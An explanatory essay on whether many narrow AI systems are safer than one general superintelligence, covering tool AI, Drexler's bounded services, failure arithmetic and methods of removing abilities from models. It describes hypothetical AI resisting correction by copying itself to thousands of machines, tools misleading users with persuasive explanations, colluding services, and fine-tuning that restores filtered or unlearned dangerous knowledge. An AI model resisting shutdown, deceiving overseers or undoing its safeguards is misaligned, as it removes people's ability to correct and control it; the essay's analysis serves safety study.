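# Many narrow AI systems or one general superintelligence: is keeping them separate safer?

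## What is being compared

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one task or a small family of tasks, while a general-purpose system does a wide range of tasks, or people can easily adapt it to do so. Many of the largest AI organisations want to build a system about as capable as a person at most mental work, and some expect to go well beyond that. Some researchers, campaigners and companies propose building many narrow systems instead, each with its own job. They hope this would bring most of the benefits with less risk of catastrophe. Whether it would depends on exactly what people keep separate and which general system they compare it with.

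### Narrow and general systems in use

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a narrow system in daily use. The company trained it only on weather data, so it cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing an email. That data was nearly 20 terabytes of information about the global atmosphere and records of almost 5,000 past storms, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). The model predicts a cyclone's path, its strength and how far its winds will reach, up to 15 days ahead. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The US National Hurricane Center has used it in official forecasts since 2025. In October 2026, as Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would hit southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's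 model correctly predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle.

Other well-known cases are AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical building blocks, and Waymo's driverless taxis, which sense the road, plan a route and drive.

Today's general systems include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families of models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, developers first train such a model on enormous amounts of varied text, images and sound to produce a "base model". They then fine-tune it for a particular use by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as X-ray images. The leading models can now do a very wide range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists some recent feats. These models proved that the equations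 of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system, for which they drafted repairs.

Many of these systems are also agents, meaning that they choose and take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Being an agent is separate from being general, though people often confuse the two. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rated four systems on four scales, where a higher number means more of the property. One of the four is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

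| System | Autonomy | Power to affect the world | Complexity of goals | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car is narrower than either chat model, yet it acts with less supervision and has more direct effects on the physical world. (Both chat models are old by now, and their successors work alone for much longer.)

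### Narrowness is a matter of degree

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale runs from a system that masters a single game, to one that masters a group of related tasks, to one that can do all human mental work. They chose a scale because an influential earlier scheme sorted systems only into "narrow" and "general", which is not detailed enough to forecast a system's impact.

It is hard to place a real system on the scale because nobody has settled what counts as one task. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social network. Its task could be "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next word", and how general it looks depends on the description chosen. AlphaFold is also hard to classify. Genewein and colleagues cite it as superhuman in a single domain, while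 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists its later version, AlphaFold 3, among general-purpose systems because researchers can adapt protein-structure models to other jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped ones. Neither classification is a mistake, since they answer slightly different questions. But if a law or contract just said "narrow", it would be open to dispute whether AlphaFold 3 qualified.

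The EU's guidelines treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of generality, but not as proof. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that a model above that threshold falls outside the category if it only does something narrow, such as forecasting weather or playing games. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a model below the threshold can fall inside the category if it does many distinct tasks well.

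El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose a different measure, the number of tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. These tasks can be counted, but the measure also lets a system with trillions of internal parameters qualify as specialised if it offers only one service. For example, a company might build a customer-service chatbot on someone else's general model. The chatbot offers one service, but the underlying model may still be able to write malicious code for anyone who gets past the chatbot's restrictions. For catastrophic risk, a system's abilities matter more than the services it offers, so a system counts as narrow here only if it actually lacks other abilities.

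A narrow system can be very capable. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess from scratch in less than a day and then decisively beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) confidently predicts that AlphaZero would win a hundred games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won one. AlphaZero's skill at chess had little effect on the wider world.

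AlphaZero is harmless both because it can do only board games and because its moves affect nothing outside the board. A Waymo car is also limited to one task, more or less, but its actions affect the world around it. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found Waymo's driverless freeway driving to be "an imminent hazard to public safety" after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. So AlphaZero shows that an enormously skilled system can be harmless, but not that narrow systems in general are.

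### Why people fear a single superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Genewein and colleagues require that it reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. AlphaFold and AlphaGo don't qualify, since each excels in only one domain. People sometimes call such systems "domain-specific superintelligences".

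The fear of a single general superintelligence rests on a short chain of reasoning:

1. Such a system has whatever skill a plan might need, whether the plan calls for programming, persuasion or biology.
2. It works as an agent, so it chooses its own course of action.
3. Its aims may be wrong, in the sense that its makers did not intend them.
4. Nobody else, human or machine, is capable enough to stop it.

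Anthony Aguirre wrote *Keep the Future Human* for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research organisation. Its executive summary attributes the danger to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Many systems have had one or two of these properties without threatening human control.

Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, asks what would happen if somebody told a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, without accounting for speed limits or pedestrians. The car may sacrifice anything the instruction leaves out. Krakovna also describes a real case in which researchers used an automatic search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers. The same kind of error could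 be much worse in a very capable agent than in this narrow system, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more computers and without being switched off. An agent with the wrong aim would then have reason to resist correction, for instance by copying itself onto thousands of machines.

These steps are not equally certain. The first is true by definition. The second is up to the builders, though they have strong commercial reasons to grant autonomy. The third is supported by examples, but only from systems much weaker than the one people fear. The fourth is the most speculative. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and whether it has rivals depends partly on how many such systems exist and who runs them. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems could not yet escape human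 control in this way but were improving in the relevant abilities, and AI has advanced a lot since then.

### Function, control and connection

"Separate" can mean at least three things. Separation of function means each system lacks the abilities the others have. Separation of control means no single person, program or goal directs them all. Separation of connection means the systems cannot send data or commands to one another, or can do so only through channels that somebody checks.

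Office software can have separation of function without the other two kinds. Microsoft 365 includes a mail service, a word processor and a calendar, and none of them can do another's job, but one company runs them all and links them closely. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that foreign intruders broke into Microsoft's cloud email in 2023, and that when services are so tightly joined, an attack can reach a customer who uses only a few of them. These are mostly ordinary programs, but anyone who sells a suite of narrow AI systems could arrange them the same way, and this becomes more common as companies put AI into everyday networked devices.

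It also matters which systems one is comparing, and counting machines is a poor way to count separate systems. A Waymo car is separate in function from a hurricane model, but two Waymo cars have the same abilities and answer to the same company. California's order of November 2026 covered only that state, yet Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market where it ran them, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. An earlier recall, in June, covered nearly 3,800 vehicles at once, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). Central control helped here because it let the company respond everywhere at once, but a bad central decision could spread just as widely. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues note that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies running in parallel.

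A proposal can easily promise one kind of separation and deliver another. Suppose a company advertises a hundred specialist assistants, all fine-tuned from one base model. Customers may think the assistants are separate in function, but they may all have the same broad ability, and one company controls them. It can be hard for anyone to vouch for the result because, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes, the builders of a base model may not know how or why others will fine-tune it. Or suppose a government splits a dominant AI company into ten competitors, each with its own general model. This separates control but not function, since each model is still general. A laboratory that keeps a general model on a computer with no network link has only separation of connection.

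### Two comparisons that people confuse

Comparing narrow systems with a general system that has greater total ability is an unequal comparison. Suppose the general system can do a thousand tasks, and ten narrow systems can do one each. The narrow systems are very likely less dangerous, but a single system that did only those ten tasks might be just as safe. In that case, the narrow systems are safer because they lack the other 990 abilities, not because they are separate.

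In an equal comparison, a thousand narrow systems can together do everything the general system can. Any difference in risk must then come from how people divide up the abilities and from who controls and connects the narrow systems.

Both comparisons are legitimate, but they suit different decisions. A government deciding whether to allow superintelligence at all needs the unequal one, and must consider which benefits it would give up. An engineer who must deliver a fixed set of abilities, and can choose between one large model and fifty small ones, needs the equal one. Evidence for one doesn't carry over to the other. AlphaZero's harmlessness is very little evidence that a thousand narrow systems that can together run a company would be harmless. Aguirre's essay moves between the two comparisons. It recommends tools that lack the dangerous combination of properties, then suggests that people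 could combine such tools into sophisticated systems under human oversight.

Narrow systems could in principle add up to a general one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that simple fixed operations, combined in the right way, can carry out any computation. On this view, every general ability is already a very large assembly of specialised ones. The argument shows that such an assembly is possible, but not that organising one would be practical. It should also worry supporters of separation a little, because it implies that specialised systems could together form the superintelligence they fear. Genewein and colleagues count large collectives of AI agents among the possible routes to superintelligence, and they imagine one form of it as a shifting market of specialists and generalists.

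Narrow systems that match a general one in ability are also harder to keep separate. Many valuable jobs need several skills in turn. To develop a drug, someone has to predict the shape of a protein, find a molecule that fits it, plan how to make the molecule and interpret the trials. Narrow systems can match a general one at such work only if results pass between them. People can carry the results by hand, but this is slow. If the systems pass them along automatically, they are no longer fully separate in connection. If nobody passes them along, the collection can't do the job, and the comparison is no longer between systems of equal ability.

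## Why separate systems might be safer

The case for separate systems grew out of a search for alternatives to a single superintelligent agent. Three texts set out most of it. Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) proposes taking away the system's power to act, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes dividing its work among many limited services, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes forbidding only a certain combination of properties. Only Drexler's is mainly about separation, but the other two help show which part of separation reduces the danger.

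### Advice without action

In 2012 Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator. People kept asking it to assess the Singularity Institute, which hoped to work out how to give a superintelligent agent aims compatible with human ones. Karnofsky declined to recommend the Institute. Even if it built its agent and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people found no mistake in the argument for the agent's safety, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. The Institute also seemed to have neglected a safer kind of system, which Karnofsky called a "tool".

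Google Maps was the main example. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, and the driver can take it, ask for another or ignore it. Karnofsky described the general pattern as two steps:

1. Using a fixed set of data, calculate which action would do best on some measure.
2. Explain that action to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives.

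An agent makes the same calculation as a tool but then carries out the action. If programmers can write the two steps separately, as they can in most software, they can leave out the part that acts. On this account, the tool also has no reason to deceive anyone, because its instructions don't reward it for what the user does next.

A tool of this kind need not be narrow. Karnofsky had in mind a system that could out-think people in every relevant field. His design separates the system from the decision to act, leaving a person to decide whether to follow its advice.

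Karnofsky also answered three objections from supporters of the Institute. Some thought an AI could become very capable only by rewriting itself, and would become an agent in the process. Karnofsky replied that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool. Others thought a tool would have to act in order to gather data. Karnofsky replied that it could report what further data would help and leave the collecting to people. Still others expected somebody to build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky replied that such a person would be unlikely to slow down to make the agent safe either, so the remedy was security measures that stop people from launching one. This last answer is a significant concession, because it means that tools keep the world safe only if something else prevents agents.

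Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Institute, replied that the plain-English description of a tool hid most of the difficulty. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend moving a pawn, but its recommendation came from a search through billions of positions, which nobody can read. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted, so their approval would rest on trust and be a weak check. Designers could require explanations that users find convincing, but a program that chooses its words for their effect on readers might do best by misleading them. He added that a lot of software already acts without human approval. Cars adjust their own stability control, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He granted that leaving out self-modification would remove one part of the problem.

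In the protein example, AlphaFold can now make a second prediction of the fold. Someone who cannot verify one system's answer may be able to check it with another, which is an argument for having several systems. Drexler later proposed a partial answer to the problem of misleading advice. Developers can optimise a planning system for how well a plan would work if people adopted it, without rewarding the system for getting people to adopt it. Drexler warned that competition might still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

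The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated tools as one of several types of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter of his 2014 book, defines the others. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own towards goals that may be very long-term. Bostrom thought it was less obvious than it seems that oracles are the safest and sovereigns the most dangerous. People can misuse an oracle that works perfectly, and much may depend on the one person who asks the questions. Each type can also more or less do the work of the others, so someone with a good enough oracle could ask it how to build a sovereign.

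Bostrom also worried that a powerful enough search for solutions resembles an agent with a goal, whatever its designers call it. The program meant to design an oscillator is a small example, since it had no intentions but still produced a makeshift radio that nobody wanted. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* even argues that an openly agent-like structure can make a system more predictable and transparent.

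By 2016 Karnofsky put less weight on the distinction between tools and agents, for reasons given in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers who discussed Bostrom's book to use the distinction as an argument, but they had not. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial, error and reward, seemed to make a good agent easier and faster to build than a good tool. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, made it hard to see how a system reached its answer, so the transparent scoring of Google Maps might not carry over. Karnofsky still thought tools had some potential, but saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

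Companies have since built agents on a large scale, and Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools tend to become agents. This is evidence about what people will build, but it doesn't show whether tools would be safer if people stuck to them. Yudkowsky's objection seems to me the serious one to answer on that question.

### A collection of bounded services

Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The book calls its model of the future Comprehensive AI Services. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) notes a parallel with Drexler's work on nanotechnology, where Drexler came to recommend precise manufacturing instead of machines that copy themselves.

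The basic unit is a service, which Rohin Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), defines as an AI system that produces a bounded result for some task using bounded resources and time. Drexler's example is translation, where the job ends once the system has translated the text it was given. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but training for quality and efficiency would direct all of it to the translation. Nothing in the job rewards the system for acquiring more computers or avoiding being switched off, whereas an agent with an open-ended aim might do either.

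However, a system with a bounded task can still have broad abilities. A translation system that knows a great deal of chemistry might answer a chemist's questions if somebody redirected it.

The next step is to automate AI research. Advances in AI gradually automate human tasks, and AI research is made up of such tasks. One service might look for better network designs, another might run tests, and another might monitor products in use. Better components then go into better research services, and progress speeds up without any system rewriting itself. Engineers have long improved machine tools this way, using lathes to make parts for better lathes. In 2017, Drexler could already point to programs that searched for better network designs, although people still had to define the range of designs to search.

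This arrangement separates development from use. A finished translation service doesn't need the tools for building AI systems, and it can stay fixed after release, so developers have time to test the exact product customers will get. Drexler thought basic research could run fast with little human guidance. Applications need more guidance, but somebody has to specify what a product should do anyway.

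Drexler's collection of specialised services includes one that makes new services. When a task comes up that no existing service can do, it trains a system for the purpose or combines several that already exist. The collection as a whole can therefore do anything a general system could, even if no single service can. So Drexler is comparing two options with equal capabilities, and he claims that the separate systems would be safer.

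Separate services might be safer partly because they exchange information through defined channels. People can see what goes into each service and infer what information it could have, even if they don't understand how it works internally. They can also have services compete with and criticise one another, and keep the important strategic decisions for themselves. Drexler thought there would then be little reason to build a general agent, and that if someone did, existing security services could help to contain it.

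In the report, Drexler warns that services could help people build dangerous agents, give more power to bad actors and produce addictive products. He says the model eases the problem of controlling general agents but does not solve it.

### Whether one large model would do the job better

Ngo's main objection is that a very powerful service is hard to make safe on its own, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

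Much depends on whether people can divide difficult work into parts. Ngo gives the example of writing his critique of Drexler, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how a service that understood the ideas could pass that impression to one that wrote the essay. People also use many of the same mental faculties for different tasks, so it may be more efficient to build those faculties once. Shah noted that in computer vision and language processing, a single deep network trained on the whole task had beaten systems that people assembled from parts. He expected services to arrive first, because they need less computation, and a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks later.

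A person or system must also decide which services to use. Ngo argued that for unfamiliar tasks, this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans. It would look a lot like the general agent that the design was supposed to avoid, and it could use every other service. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, but they would still disagree about whether a system divided this way can compete.

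The human role could also disappear. If a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's execution of it, the company saves time by removing the executive. It might then combine its AI services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

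In the discussion of Shah's summary, the commenter Wei Dai asked what would happen if someone requested a plan to cure cancer from a bounded planning service. The service might finish promptly and have no long-term goals, yet produce a plan that involved human extinction. Shah answered that the danger would be in the plan, where people could find it more easily than inside an agent. That helps if someone reads the plan, but Wei Dai was imagining a developer in a hurry who removes the human-readable output and feeds the plan straight to other machines.

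Neither critic thought that services were as dangerous as a unified agent. Ngo expected services to replace people in most jobs that require difficult mental work well before a single superhuman system existed, and judged a superintelligence made of services significantly less likely than a unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe. But Ngo doubted that such a world would last long, expecting unified agents to eventually overtake the services.

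Drexler's report came out one month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, and large language models then changed how AI was developed. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, criticises the report for neglecting foundation models (broadly trained base models). The report had left the impression that people would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy.

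Drexler revisited the report in 2023 and accepted part of this. Specialised services had seemed likely to come from specialised systems, but one technology could now translate, summarise, hold conversations and write code. This weakened the argument that a general agent would be too complex to be worth building. Drexler still thought the report's model described how people use AI, since companies adapt general systems to particular roles and combine them with other software. Drexler also still thought that a single powerful agent is riskier and harder to build than an equally capable group of task-focused ones.

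That defence keeps the roles separate but gives up much of the separation of function, since one model has the same abilities in every role. Drexler acknowledged that a language model that can imitate many kinds of people could readily attempt the worst sorts of agent-like behaviour.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre wrote after these developments and did not assume that useful systems would be specialised. The essay defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at mental tasks. The danger lies in systems that are high in all three. *Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on what to build instead, sorts systems roughly as follows.

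| What the system has | Example | Aguirre's view |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, without breadth or great skill | A bot that bids in auctions | Among the least problematic |
| Generality, without autonomy or great skill | A small language model | Among the least problematic |
| Great skill in a narrow, controllable form | AlphaGo | Among the least problematic |
| Two of the properties | A skilled, general oracle that only answers questions | Useful, but riskier and in need of major effort to manage |
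| All three at a high level | Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence | Do not build |

The usual argument about superintelligence depends on all three properties, so it fails if any one of them is removed. Making systems narrow is therefore one of three options. Another is Karnofsky's tool, which lacks autonomy.

Aguirre thinks the permitted systems can still do harm, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. He says people should make the key decisions, and the makers of any system that acts by itself should guarantee limits on what it can do. The guarantee should give a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. Ideally, the reason would be a mathematical proof that the program has some property, such as that a person can shut it down. In 2025 such proofs were possible for short programs and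 simple properties, and Aguirre called extending them to AI systems very ambitious.

*Engineering the future* also acknowledges drawbacks. Cures for diseases would take longer without a superintelligence. Even permitted tools could give criminals the skills of a team of chemists, impersonate people, displace workers and manipulate customers. Aguirre thinks such risks are probably manageable while the tools remain about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. The larger benefits would still be available after a delay, but not after a catastrophe.

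The start of the forbidden region is harder to define, because all three properties come in degrees. Aguirre could describe the systems of March 2025 as lacking at least one of them. Today's leading models, which can carry out long programming projects and prove new theorems, are much closer to having all three. A government that adopted the scheme now might have to restrict products that companies already sell, which is politically much harder than forbidding products that don't yet exist.

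### How separation could reduce risk

These proposals rely on several different mechanisms, which can succeed or fail independently of one another.

The simplest reason separate systems might be safer is that a system cannot use an ability it lacks. If a protein-structure model acquired a harmful aim, it still could not write a persuasive email to a laboratory. This protection works even if the system's aims are wrong and nobody is watching it, provided that it really lacks the ability. In an equal comparison with one general system, though, the narrow systems together have all the same abilities, so the protection lasts only as long as they cannot call on one another.

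A narrow system can also do harm because it lacks an ability. A car trained only to drive has no general knowledge from which to infer that a passenger in a hurry still wants it to avoid hitting pedestrians. Its makers must either build in the relevant limits or let it consult a broader model, which makes the systems less separate. Drexler suggested that AI could learn from news, law, fiction and advice columns to predict which actions people would approve of, and that other systems could check their plans against those predictions. In 2023 he observed that language models had made this possible.

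Narrower systems may also be easier to test, because each has fewer kinds of behaviour to examine. Suppose testers want to try every pair of tasks, in case two tasks that are harmless alone cause trouble together. A system with ten tasks has 45 pairs, and one with a thousand tasks has 499,500. If developers divide the thousand tasks among a hundred systems of ten tasks each, only 4,500 pairs remain inside individual systems. The other 495,000 pairs are now split between systems, and testers can safely skip them only if the systems aren't connected in ways that let them affect one another.

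A system with few tasks can still face many situations. A driverless car encounters a wide variety of them on the road, as Waymo's trouble with construction zones showed. Narrowness helps testers most when the inputs are also limited, as in a board game.

Separate systems may also have no common goal. A single agent with a wrong aim can direct all its abilities towards it, whereas a translation system, a weather model and a chip-design system have no particular aim in common. Drexler argues that a group need not behave like a rational agent with a goal even if each of its members does, since they can compete or obstruct one another. He also thinks designers can easily disrupt collusion.

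A group without a common goal can still behave badly. Drexler notes that societies and organisations may be drawn towards preserving themselves and acquiring resources, and a company full of AI services would face the same commercial pressures as any other company. A common goal can also come from outside. If one manager or overseeing program assigns all the tasks, the services all work towards that manager's or program's aim, however limited each service is. Avoiding a common goal therefore depends more on separating control than on separating functions.

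Finally, people can replace a small system more easily than a large one. When Waymo took its cars off freeways, hurricane forecasts continued. If one system had provided both, switching it off would have stopped the forecasts too, so its operators would have had a stronger reason to keep it running despite the fault. A small system is harder to replace when other services depend on it. A translation service that supplies twenty other programs may be nearly as difficult to remove as a general system, unless its operators keep a substitute ready.

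### The arithmetic of independent failures

Separate systems might also fail at different times. Suppose one general system has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, and it is replaced with ten narrow systems that each do a tenth of the work and have the same 1% yearly chance.

If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten systems work throughout the year is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 9.6%. The chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. At that rate, the expected wait would be billions of times the age of the universe. This figure is not credible for real machines, because it depends entirely on the assumption that the failures are independent.

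So suppose instead that a tenth of each system's failure chance comes from a cause common to all of them, such as a flaw in a shared base model, a bad update from one supplier or an attack that works on every system. Each system then has a chance of about 0.9% of failing alone, and there is a 0.1% chance that the common cause strikes and they all fail together. If *p* is each system's chance of failure, *b* is the share due to the common cause and *n* is the number of systems, then

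chance that all fail ≈ *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)ⁿ.

With these figures, the first term is 0.001 and the second is negligible. The chance of total failure is about 0.1%, a tenth of the general system's 1% but far more than 10⁻²⁰. The table shows the result for other shares.

| Share of failure chance from a common cause | At least one of ten fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 10⁻²⁰ |
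| 1% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

Adding more systems does little to prevent total failure if they can all fail from a common cause. If that cause accounts for 10% of each system's failures, two systems bring the chance of total failure down to about 0.11%, and ten lower it only to 0.10%. Going from two systems to ten also raises the chance that at least one fails from 1.9% to 8.7%. Removing a common cause would do more to prevent total failure than dividing the work among more systems.

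In this example, the general system has a 1% chance of losing all the work, and each of the ten narrow systems has a 1% chance of losing a tenth of it, so the expected loss is 1% of the work either way. Separation replaces rare total losses with more frequent small ones. This is better if a total loss is more than ten times as bad as losing one system, as it would be if society could recover from the small loss but not from the large one.

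Replacing one general system with ten equally reliable narrow ones increases the risk if any one of them could cause a catastrophe by itself. If the systems fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is nearly ten times the chance that a single system fails. To bring that chance back down to 1%, each narrow system would have to fail about a tenth as often as the general one, which easier testing might achieve for some tasks. If a catastrophe required at least three of the ten to fail in the same year, the chance would be about 0.01% with independent failures and 0.11% with the 10% common cause, so separation would help in both cases.

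The 10% share is only an illustration, and the share could be much higher in real collections of AI systems. Ten services that a company has fine-tuned from one base model may have most of their weaknesses in common. Deliberate attacks increase the risk further, because someone who discovers how to break one service can quickly try the same method on the other nine. To achieve the lower figures in the table, developers would need systems with different training data, base models and suppliers, and they would lose some of the savings that make a shared model attractive.

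## Making a system narrow and checking that it is

Much of the case for separation depends on whether developers can make a system truly lack an ability. They can try to narrow a system by training it on a single kind of data, keeping dangerous material out of a broad model's training, removing an ability after training, fine-tuning a general model for one job, or telling a general model what to do and withholding some tools. The later developers impose the limit, the more ability usually remains in the system and the less work it takes to restore it.

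### Training on one kind of data

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is about as deeply limited as any modern AI system, because it contains no knowledge of chemistry or persuasion that anyone could recover. It also takes atmospheric measurements as input, so a user can't ask it for help with either. Someone could overwrite it by training it on text, but that would be little easier than training a new language model from scratch.

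A narrow model can more easily learn tasks close to its original one. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, learned only from genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, because they didn't want it to help anyone design one. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, then fine-tuned the public model on viruses that infect people, and it got better at predicting viral sequences it had never seen. A model that can't write an email can still need only a little more training to gain a dangerous ability in biology.

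Training on one kind of data also works badly when the job involves language. If a developer trained a legal assistant only on court judgments, the training data would still contain material on frauds, poisonings and explosives, because people go to court over them. The assistant would probably also handle clients' questions poorly, because clients don't write like judges, and the obvious remedy is to add more varied text. The method suits jobs that use measurements, images, molecules or moves in a game. For jobs that require conversation, developers nearly always start from a broad model.

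### Leaving dangerous material out of a broad model

A developer who needs a broad model can still leave some subjects out of its training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a large public test of this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used all the text for one model, and for the others they removed biology documents that might help someone build a weapon.

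Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 relevant documents. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight through.
2. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, read the rest and judged whether each was really about the dangerous subject or just used some of its vocabulary.

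The whole filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught. These made up 8.4% of the documents in the main training set and must have included a lot of harmless science.

Measuring the result was difficult. The standard test of this knowledge uses four-option multiple-choice questions, so random guessing should score 25%, but the researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a 1,076-question version in which they never show the model the options together and instead measure the probability it assigns to each answer separately.

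The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. They did somewhat better on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for such tests. Their scores on unrelated subjects, from law to everyday physical common sense, did not appear to fall.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored none of the knowledge.

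This is good evidence that filtering is harder to undo than other methods, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which somebody could rent for roughly a hundred dollars. A government or a well-funded criminal group could continue an attack for much longer. The models were also small and, by design, not competitive even for their size. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from what it knows.

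Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it gets after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models did well, because they could still read and reason about facts they hadn't learned in training. An AI agent with a search engine gets information in the same way. The researchers add that where such information is easy to find, a person could search for it without the AI, so the AI may not help much.

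The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps a model on its own servers. The company could leave a dangerous subject out of the model, store the material in a separate database, and connect the two only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. The model's ability in that subject would then depend on a connection the company can cut.

Filtering has since improved. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out medical knowledge by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to neighbouring subjects. Filtering worked better as models grew. Their largest filtered model was only about as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, kept the dangerous text but trained the model so that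 the text's effects collected in a reserved group of parameters, which they then deleted. Restoring the deleted ability took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as restoring it after a standard method had removed it from a finished model.

All of this produces a general model with a gap in it, not a narrow system. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still do everything else that models of their size can. Filtering also suits facts better than skills. Detailed knowledge of a pathogen appears in fairly few documents, whereas examples of planning, persuasion and deception appear throughout novels, news and office email. A model trained without all of those examples would not understand people.

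### Removing an ability after training

Most developers start with an already trained model, so they can't filter its training data. They can instead try "unlearning", which means changing the model so that it loses a particular ability.

One of the strongest methods is circuit breaking. The developer collects harmful and harmless examples and records the pattern of activity each produces inside the network. Further training then pushes the patterns for harmful examples in an unrelated direction while keeping those for harmless examples the same. Asking about the forbidden subject then scrambles the model's internal processing and its answer.

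O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with filtering. The two did about equally well when tested with plain questions, but they differed when the researchers changed the models or gave them help.

| What the researchers did | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it on unrelated encyclopedia text | Still ignorant | Knowledge soon returned |
| Fine-tuned it at length on the dangerous subject | Substantial resistance | Much weaker resistance |
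| Gave it a passage containing the answer | Answered well | Mostly failed to answer |
| Fine-tuned it, then gave it the passage | Answered well | Answered well |

The first row matters most for ordinary businesses. A company that takes a model with circuit breaking and fine-tunes it on internal documents may accidentally restore the dangerous knowledge, even if none of the documents cover that subject.

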